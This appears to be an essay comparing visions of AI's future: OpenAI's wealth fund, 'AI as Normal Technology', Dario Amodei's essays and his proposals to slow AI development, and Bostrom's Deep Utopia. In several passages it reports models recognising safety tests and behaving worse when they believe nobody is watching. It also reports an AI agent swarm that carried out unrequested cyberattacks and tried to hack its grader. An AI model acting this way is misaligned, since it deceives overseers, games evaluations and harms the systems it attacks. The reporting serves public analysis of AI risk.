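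OpenAI doesn't specify where the fund's first assets would come from. Altman has separately suggested an annual levy, payable in shares, of 2.5% of the market value of companies above a certain size. If each company issued new shares to pay the levy and the fund never sold any, after *n* years the fund would own 1 − 0.975ⁿ of each company, which is 22% after 10 years, 40% after 20 and a majority after 28.

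The first payments would be small. In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5% of the company. At the $850 billion valuation in Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026), that stake would be worth $42.5 billion. This is about $125 of capital for each of 340 million Americans, and the yearly income from it would be smaller.

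Alaska's oil fund shows how much capital a useful dividend takes. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary*, it holds more than $89 billion and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. Alaska has about 740,000 people, so that is roughly $120,000 per person. A national fund with the same amount per person would need about $41 trillion. AI companies might eventually be worth enough to provide that much, and OpenAI's plan makes most sense if they are. But people could lose their jobs years before the fund had grown enough to support them.

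The plan is vaguer about control. A share normally carries a claim on profits and a vote, but OpenAI's description of the fund covers only the profits. Who would cast the fund's votes is left open, and that would matter a lot once the fund owned 40% of a company. Fortune (2026) raises other questions about any such fund, including who would choose the investments and what would happen if AI shares fell.

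Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have a say as well as a share of the money. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues for a fund with a far larger stake than the one OpenAI discussed. Public ownership on this scale would give a lot of power to whoever ran the government. Axios points out that even a 5% stake would give the government a financial interest in decisions about limiting a model's release. The Hoover Institution considers keeping management independent of politics the central challenge for any public fund. But managers whom politicians can't direct are also hard for voters to direct, so a more independent fund would give the public less control over AI.

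Other proposals on OpenAI's list do concern control, such as audits of the most capable models, legal limits on how governments use AI, and ways for the public to influence how AI systems behave. But OpenAI also writes that some systems may need to be "controlled for safety", and that taking part in the AI economy shouldn't depend on access to the most powerful models. This is a retreat from Altman's second step, which was to spread superintelligence itself. There may be excellent safety reasons for it, but the public would get dividends and weaker models while companies and governments kept the strongest ones.

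Some critics doubt that OpenAI is sincere. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, argues that the paper gives cover to "regulatory nihilism" (Fortune, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial* criticizes the section on helping workers found AI businesses for giving state and federal government no stated role. A wealth fund could still be a good idea even if OpenAI proposed it for selfish reasons. A bigger problem is that nearly everything depends on legislatures acting in time. OpenAI itself warns that institutions and safety nets could fall behind "unless policy keeps pace with technological change" (quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*).

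### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect institutions to have much more time. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool which people and organisations can and should keep under control, and that its largest effects will take decades. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

They distinguish the invention of a technology from innovation, which is its use in products, and diffusion, which is its spread through society. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion. Most of the economic effect comes with diffusion, which is slow because organisations have to change how they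 work. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, since owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise production around it. Hospitals and courts have further reason to be slow, because their mistakes can ruin lives. Test scores reveal little about any of this, because tests such as the bar exam differ from the work lawyers do each day.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a system's intelligence matters less for control than its power to affect the world, and that people decide how much power to grant it. Engineers already have methods for limiting that power, such as audits, fail-safes and the rule of "least privilege", under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires. As AI does more of the work, they expect more people to be employed to specify and supervise it.

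Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose "nonproliferation", which means keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands. A marketer's request for a persuasive email can be indistinguishable from a fraudster's, so they would rather improve defences at the receiving end, such as email filters. They also argue that restrictions are hard to enforce and make everyone dependent on a few companies. They prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan summarises the advice as "improve resilience, promote diffusion".

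This advice is sensible for fraud and most accidents, but much less helpful against harms that people couldn't recover from, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover. People who fear the present course worry mainly about harms of that kind.

### The normal-technology view in 2026

The claim about slow diffusion is the one that events have supported best. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and software engineers still have jobs. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) compare such work to a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to make, making it, and delivering it. AI compresses the middle layer, but they think better AI alone won't automate the other two. This description fits what has happened so far, but the prediction is much less certain, because AI companies are also trying to teach their models to decide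 what to do next.

Even a determined critic, the blogger oliviahelens, accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But the blogger expects two of their firmer predictions to fail: that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, and that it won't do much better than them at persuading people to act against their own interests.

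Narayanan and Kapoor also thought there were few mental tasks in which AI could leave people far behind, as it has in chess. This claim has held up badly in mathematics. They could fairly reply that mathematics resembles chess, because a computer can check a proof without slow feedback from the outside world, such as whether a patient recovers. But that reply would limit their claim to tasks that need such feedback.

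AI research may not need much diffusion. A company can use a new model in its own research the day training finishes, without having to persuade hospitals or satisfy regulators. The intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* happens inside one company, so slow adoption by law firms is little evidence against it. Experiments still take time, but AI does a growing share of the work at the leading companies, which weakens the argument that slow diffusion will keep the whole process slow.

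Narayanan and Kapoor don't think one impressive model should change anyone's mind, and they apply the same standard to disappointing ones. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them new readers, because a single product is such weak evidence about the course of AI. If so, decisive evidence about their view may arrive too late to help much in choosing a policy now.

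The word "control" raises a different problem. The forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee that chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. They could still overrule the AI, at least formally. But those who did might lose out to competitors, as in gradual disempowerment, and slow diffusion does not address that worry.

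### What the disagreement is about

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson says the big question is whether AI is normal. That question combines several disagreements, and optimists are divided on them.

Altman's view of the speed of change is closer to *AI 2027*'s than to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Better measurements of how much AI accelerates AI research would help settle the disagreement, as would evidence of whether the gains spread quickly to the rest of the economy.

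People divide differently over how hard alignment is. Narayanan and Kapoor see misalignment as a defect that engineers can test for and contain by limiting permissions. Altman expects that "some things will go really wrong" and that society will learn from them. Ordinary engineering does improve this way, but only when failures are visible and someone is still able to fix them. Pessimists fear a system that behaves well in tests because it recognises them as tests. OpenAI takes a related danger seriously enough to propose plans for containing AI systems that "cannot be easily recalled", as quoted in Patheos' *OpenAI’s Proposed “Industrial Policy”*.

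A good outcome also depends on how well institutions adapt. OpenAI's precedents are the Progressive Era and the New Deal, when American governments introduced labour protections and social insurance for an industrial economy. These examples are encouraging, but the reforms took decades, and the workers who demanded them could strike in an economy that needed their labour. Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* warns that AI could leave much less time to adjust. The most worrying case combines beliefs from both sets of optimists, with AI research moving as fast as Altman hopes and institutions changing as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor observe.

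## Machines of Loving Grace and its author's later call for a slower pace

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to advance at about the pace Altman expects, but he worries far more about what could go wrong. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes a good outcome and includes dates and percentages. In 2026 he wrote four more essays on how to reach that outcome. In January he called a substantial slowdown untenable, but by September he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

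Amodei has a large financial interest in this argument. He co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, competes with OpenAI and sold shares to the public in autumn 2026. Any rule about how fast companies may build AI would affect what those shares are worth.

### What a country of geniuses would have to wait for

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields that can do anything a person can do through a computer. It would work alone for days or weeks and could direct robots or laboratory equipment. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could exist as early as 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he thought it would probably exist after another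 year or two if the trend continued.

Amodei rejects both the idea that such a country would transform the world in days and the idea that it would make little difference. He asks what else would run short once intelligence is plentiful, just as an air force can have plenty of pilots but no planes for them to fly.

Amodei's list of limits on intelligence begins with the speed of the physical world, because cells take days to grow however intelligent the researcher is. Data can also be scarce. For example, particle physicists have plenty of theories but can't choose between them without results from a bigger accelerator. Some systems are so chaotic that even a far greater intelligence could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws and habits also slow things down, and an aligned AI wouldn't break them. Finally, nothing can get around the laws of physics. Amodei expects intelligence to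 find ways past many of the other limits eventually, for example by inventing cell tests that replace animal tests.

In a footnote he applied this to AI research. He thought AI would probably help to build better AI, but that this would matter less than people imagine, because the other limits would still hold back its effects. In 2026 he gave the same feedback loop as his first reason for slowing down. The two views are compatible, since slow experiments can delay a cancer drug without delaying the next model. But if both are right, dangers that need only software, such as cyberattacks, will tend to arrive before the cures.

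### A century of medicine in a decade

Amodei started out as a biologist, and his most careful argument is about biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR gene editing or mRNA vaccines. He thinks better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once.

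At ten times the pace, 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

By the end of that period, he expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and most genetic ones, and to prevent Alzheimer's. He thinks cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95% or more, and notes in support that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take about 148 years. To reach 95%, AI would therefore have to improve on the old trend as well as compress it into fewer years.

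He also expects the human lifespan to double, to about 150 years. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, so he considers another doubling "on trend". The argument is weak because the earlier gain came mostly from saving children and the next would have to come from slowing ageing, a difference Amodei acknowledges. He also cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. He admits that nobody may be able to tell within ten years whether the doubling has happened.

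Amodei guesses that within the same ten years, AI-assisted science could also cure or prevent most depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress, though conditions that involve the brain's structure, such as psychopathy, may be harder to treat. He also hopes it will help with everyday bad temper and poor concentration, and give people more moments of love, beauty and inspiration. He does not expect mind uploading, the copying of a human brain into software, in that time.

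A cure also has to get through clinical trials. In 2024 Amodei argued that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, and that very effective ones could get through in about a year. Regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months. In June 2026, though, Amodei said the process typically takes seven to eight years and warned that without reform AI would "jam or overload this system". At that speed, a drug discovered in the third year of the compressed century would reach patients in the tenth or eleventh. He is most confident of progress in medicine, but even there much of the timetable depends on governments changing their rules.

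### Poverty, democracy and work

Amodei thinks market forces will drive AI development and deliver many of its benefits, unless there is a disaster. He is less sure that the benefits will reach poor people, and he doesn't expect markets to protect democracy.

He gives income per person as about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He thinks that within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI arriving, perhaps half of its health benefits could reach even the poorest countries. He suggests that a good goal would be for people in developing countries to be healthier by then than people in rich countries are today. This is easier to imagine than an economic equivalent because of cheap vaccines and eradication campaigns, one of which wiped out smallpox.

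Amodei offers a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions, made with advice from AI, and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. China's figure was about $13,000 when he wrote. Starting from $2,000, growth of 20% a year gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so it would take the full ten years to get there. The fastest-growing East Asian economies grew at about half the rate he describes. Amodei says the scenario is not what happens by default.

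Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace, and some reason to fear the opposite, because it makes propaganda and surveillance easier. In 2024 he proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, keep chips from its adversaries and build a military lead. The coalition would then share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it, until its rivals found it better to join than to compete. He calls the best result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union fell. Within countries, he hopes AI could help dissidents organise, make courts less biased and help people claim the public services they are entitled to. He admits that these ideas are vague and perhaps unrealistically utopian.

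Amodei worries more about how people will support themselves without work than about whether they will find meaning. He points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind, and he enjoys playing video games that others play better. For a while, people could earn more by doing the tenth of each job that AI can't do. Eventually AI would be so good and so cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. He also mentions the possibility of an economy of AI systems that distribute resources to people, using some judgement ultimately derived from human values.

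That last arrangement is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because people would live on whatever the machines decided to give them. Amodei later accepted much of their concern, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that democracy may stop working once people lose their economic leverage.

### From transparency to a speed limit

*The Adolescence of Technology* describes the dangers on the way to the good outcome. Amodei imagines a national security adviser who learns that 50 million geniuses have appeared somewhere in the world. They might be hostile. If they were obedient, terrorists might use a few of them, or a dictator might control them all. Even peaceful ones could put most people out of work or change life too quickly for anyone to cope. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which reported on the 38-page essay before publication, described it as a warning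 of "real danger" unless people intervene quickly and intelligently.

Amodei rejects the argument that AI will inevitably seek power. He thinks a model picks up a mixture of human-like personalities from its training text and doesn't pursue just one goal. But he thinks some of those personalities could be dangerous, and that tests might not reveal them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and a test model behaved worse when researchers altered it internally to make it believe nobody was evaluating it. He also doubts that AI systems could simply police one another, because companies train them in similar ways and they may fail in similar ways.

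Despite all this, in January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on. He allowed only for "a slight moderation". In his view, export controls on chips could hold autocracies back for a few years, and democracies could use part of that lead to proceed more carefully.

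By June Amodei wanted binding regulation. Until then Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, which make companies publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei said Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that the most advanced AI posed real risks to cybersecurity. He proposed a system modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Outside experts would test large models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that could make the other risks worse. The government could block a model that failed.

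He also wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, and to give anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. He wrote that it might not be safe to entrust AI fully to either governments or companies. But he still didn't ask companies to build it more slowly.

### Two reasons to slow down

He called for a slower pace in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One of his reasons was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of models. He argued that this process, if unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

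His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. By Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The swarm also tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

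Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this, and he is describing a competitor's failure, though he adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The incident supports one part of *AI 2027*, since these agents worked together towards something their developer didn't want. It is much weaker evidence for the part in which AI systems hide their plans, because these agents were easy to notice.

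Amodei doesn't regret opposing a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he thinks researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

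His plan has three steps. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of development, with help from governments where competition law might prevent this. Third, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

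In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law with five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.
2. A government agency or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block their training or use.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
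4. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones.
5. The government would govern the pace itself, by stopping models from passing set levels of capability until safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei has changed his mind less than the titles of his essays suggest. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", and he still wanted export controls to keep China behind. In effect, he is proposing to slow down by using up the lead he hoped in January to build. He changed his mind more about China. In January he couldn't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop, but by September he thought it was worth trying to coordinate.

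### How much time the measures buy

Anthropic has started to apply the plan to itself. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period.

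In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company would lose little progress because research would continue during those six weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence ("ASI").

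| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
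| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A waiting period achieves more than a single delay because it applies to every new model. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even a 60-day wait for each model adds up to a delay of only about four months, while Amodei hoped for a year or two. The two sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress and could share its errors, but that model of progress would have to be wrong by a factor of about three for the 60-day waits to add up to even one year.

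The estimate of 2 to 3 days is a reasonable objection to the claim that Anthropic has slowed the arrival of dangerous AI, but it addresses Anthropic's stated purpose less fully. If the company uses the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even though the model's capabilities arrive almost on time. Outsiders can't easily check whether the company is using the time that way. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would be using its computers for later stages of training anyway. Embedded evaluators could answer that question if they were free to publish their findings.

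The mathematician Olle Häggström wants the industry to stop. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that the slower speed in his comparison should have been 85, not 50.

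Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step, and according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), he said the period could grow. He also argues that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks could be a large part of Anthropic's lead but a tiny part of the time alignment needs. If so, no company can slow down enough by itself, which is a good argument for the law Amodei wants over relying on voluntary steps.

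### A leading company that asks for limits

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, objects to who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere, but writes that he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He thinks every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company will revise whatever gets in its way.

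Anthropic does have a commercial interest in coordinated pacing. A rule that slows every company equally helps to preserve the leader's position, and Amodei recommends coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A law that requires what Anthropic already does would cost its competitors more than it would cost Anthropic. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the day of the November essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't see the announcement as a disaster for the company. Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they personally stand to gain from a high share price but not the power that comes with running the leading AI company.

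None of this shows that the proposals are bad, since a slowdown can be a good idea even if a leading AI developer suggests it. Karpf's more useful criticism is about how the proposals would work. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can fine them, but Anthropic can send away an evaluator it has invited in. Karpf also notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs paying around $400,000. Evaluators who earn much less will be tempted to apply for one, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

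METR's blunt review of Anthropic's risk report in October suggests that outside evaluators can still criticise the company, but METR couldn't make Anthropic act on the criticism. The November proposals partly answer Karpf's objection. Amodei asked for compulsory evaluators and a government that can block models. He also wrote, in passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect companies from being sued. These proposals go far beyond self-regulation, but a sceptic can reasonably wait to see whether Anthropic still supports them once they are in a bill.

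### Whether care is enough

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports much of the proposed law but complains that Amodei asserts the good outcome without arguing for it. Amodei writes that "with the right choices" people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe this, because Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if competent engineering and moderate caution are enough.

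The complaint is not quite fair to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei says openly that he is describing a world in which everything goes right. In January he also gave reasons for optimism about alignment. Anthropic trains Claude on a written "constitution" of values, because teaching a model a character seems to carry over to new situations better than giving it a list of rules. Researchers can also identify tens of millions of concepts inside a model and look there for signs of deception. This suggests that alignment work can reduce the risk, but not how small the risk can become or how long that would take. Lifland thinks making it "very small" would require many years of slowdown, so the disagreement on this point is about how hard the technical problem is.

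Amodei also relies on a "Race to the Top", in which one successful company behaves responsibly and others copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach, but he and Amodei both acknowledge that it works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds everyone up. If Anthropic's own standards are too low, as Mowshowitz believes, its competitors will copy them and also move faster.

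### China

Since 2024 Amodei has wanted democracies to stay ahead of China in AI, which may conflict with the rest of his programme. In June he argued for keeping that lead by writing that a country with powerful AI, facing one three years behind, could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. A Chinese official who believed this would conclude that China must never fall three years behind, and would have good reason to steal models, smuggle chips and spend less time on safety. The entente of democracies is supposed to end with its rivals accepting a bargain, but they would first have to watch it build an overwhelming military advantage.

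Critics have made similar points. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls the June essay "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* links Amodei's fear of Chinese AI to his company's help for the United States, and treats the combination of nationalism and AI weapons as a danger in itself.

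Amodei answers that the rivalry exists whatever he recommends, and that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. He would let countries with different systems join the coalition if they met its standards, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. But he wants to deny China the chips it needs to compete while asking it to cooperate on safety. The United States and the Soviet Union managed something similar when they agreed to limit nuclear weapons while restricting trade with each other.

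Lifland would put the steps in a different order. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown like the one in *AI 2040: Plan A*. He would resume development only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei objects that a pause risks letting an authoritarian state build powerful AI first. He estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which limits how long a unilateral pause could safely last. It also limits his own plan, because he wants an extra year or two for alignment, which is longer than the lead.

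## Deep Utopia and the question of what people would want

Amodei doesn't expect people to lack meaning without work, because most of them already enjoy things that others do better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about a world where that answer might not be enough. His earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt with how AI could go wrong and did much to start the public debate about it. In *Deep Utopia* he supposes that everything goes right and asks what people would have left to do.

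Twenty years earlier, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had tried to avoid answering such questions himself. He proposed having an AI predict what humanity would want after careful thought and using that prediction to answer them, an approach he called coherent extrapolated volition.

### A solved world

In Bostrom's "solved world", technology has developed about as far as it can. Everyone is rich, machines do everything better than people, and the usual causes of conflict are gone. People can change their bodies and minds more or less as they like.

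The writer Calum Chace finds this implausible, because every problem people have solved so far has revealed new ones. But people could be superfluous even if new problems kept appearing, as long as AI dealt with each one better than they could.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could be superfluous. In the first, "shallow redundancy", nobody needs to work for a living. He considers this the easier problem and proposes a culture that teaches people to enjoy leisure, with more room for art, sport, nature, games and conversation. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, finds this part of the book especially persuasive, partly because Bostrom can point to historical examples.

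"Deep redundancy" affects leisure as well, since much of what people do in their free time is a means to something else. Many people exercise to get fit, for example, but they wouldn't need to if tiny machines could condition their bodies overnight. They also wouldn't need to study a language if an AI could put it directly into their brains. Amodei would still have a reason to play video games, because he plays them for fun, but a hobby that people value partly for its results would lose some of its point.

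Raising a child is a harder case. Parents today feed, comfort and teach their children, who would suffer if nobody did. But if a robot could do all of this better, and never got tired or lost its temper, parents who insisted on doing it themselves might be making their child slightly worse off. Chace adds that parenting couldn't fill a very long life, since twenty years spent raising a child would be only 2% of a thousand-year life.

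### What a parent could get back

Bostrom answers with what The Independent calls "five rings of defence". Each gives the redundant parent something back.

The simplest is pleasure, which is a large part of Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008). This short forerunner of the book is written as a letter from the reader's possible future self, who says of pleasure, "We sprinkle it in our tea." The future self urges people to defeat ageing and eventually move their minds to something more durable than a brain, to expand their intelligence and senses, and to raise their well-being far above anything they know.

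People tend to distrust bliss on demand because the nearest things to it today are drugs. In his *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a better version, in which someone walks through the woods at sunrise feeling the joy they felt when their first child was born. Such bliss would protect a parent from misery, but it gives nobody a reason to be a parent, because a person could feel the same joy without having a child.

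Richer experience gives the parent something real to pay attention to. Bostrom writes that with a greater capacity for appreciation, "a duck's beak can fascinate for weeks". A child's first sentences are more interesting than a duck's beak. But the parent might still only be watching while the robot did the work.

Parents can take part in activities done for their own sake. A father playing hide-and-seek with his daughter isn't trying to produce anything, so there is no output for a machine to produce more efficiently. Bostrom also thinks some simple enjoyments keep their value when repeated. He suggests that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one they drank a century earlier.

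Play may still lack difficulty and the chance of failure. "Artificial purpose" can supply both. People can choose a goal that includes how they must reach it. Taking a helicopter to the top of Everest doesn't count as climbing it, and if a father and daughter decide to build a boat with their own hands, no robot can do it for them. However, the father and daughter would know they had made up the need for the boat.

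Ties to other people and to traditions give people purposes they haven't just made up. Bostrom's examples include caring for someone you love and making a gift by hand. A person might also keep a promise to a dead grandmother or fast on a holy day, and neither would count if a machine did it. In an interview with Johnathan Bi, Bostrom said that if a superior robot secretly replaced a parent, something of value would be lost even if nobody noticed, because the child's relationship with that particular person would have ended.

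This is the most convincing of the five replies, but it works best for relationships that already exist. A newborn baby has no history with anyone, so parents deciding whether they or a robot should bring it up couldn't appeal to an existing bond. They could say that they badly want to be parents, which is a good reason for them but not obviously a good one for the baby.

### Whether the replies are enough

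People in a solved world could change their brains so that they never feel bored, but Chace points out that this wouldn't make their lives any less boring. He cites Bostrom's example from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a man rewires himself to enjoy carving chair legs and carves hundreds of thousands of them. The man is perfectly happy, but most readers wouldn't want to be him.

Whether his life has meaning depends on one's theory of meaning. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to be directed at the good in a way that produces something of value. If machines produce everything better, people can't meet this condition. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good, which people in utopia could do better than anyone can now. He develops a theory of meaning that allows for this, but Hammerton notes that he doesn't systematically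 defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't say how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning, so the book can't settle whether giving up meaning for pleasure would be worthwhile.

Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from your genes and training plan exactly what you would lift in two years, there would be little reason to hold the contest. And if athletes could buy new bodies, the richest would win. Religion might not survive either if superintelligence worked out which religion, if any, was true. If a particular faith turned out to be true, he thinks going to church might feel like doing one's taxes, and if atheism did, there would be nobody to worship.

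A group could answer him by banning the predictions and the new bodies. Bostrom briefly suggests going further, with zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls really dies. Alexander likes this idea best, but asks what should happen when the climber lies injured in a crevasse and begs for rescue, and whether people should be allowed to give up the right to be saved. Superintelligence wouldn't remove disagreements like this, so he suggests politics might remain a source of purpose.

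The economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom has asked only what people like himself would enjoy. In his Overcoming Bias post *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Hanson describes these people as "leftist academics in rich Western societies" and notes that the book has little to offer anyone who cares most about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. The objection is fair, though it doesn't show that Bostrom's replies fail for people like him. It also means that a solved world would need some way to decide between people who want very different things from it.

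### What Fred would have wanted

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would grant his request without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the choice Fred would have made if he had known where the diamond was.

To find the volition of humanity, an AI would model people's minds and predict how their wishes would develop under several changes:

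- They would know more, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes.
- They would think faster. Someone with a complicated plan for getting a banana might find a much simpler one after another week's thought.
- They would be more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve but also wishes he were free of hatred, and would be horrified by the murder once the hatred had gone, then killing Steve is not part of his volition.
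- They would have "grown up farther together", since people's values develop through contact with one another and not in isolation.

The AI would also estimate how reliable each prediction was. Yudkowsky calls a volition "spread" if it could turn out in many ways, and "muddled" if it contradicts itself. He uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might find the wishes of a vastly more intelligent Fred incomprehensible.

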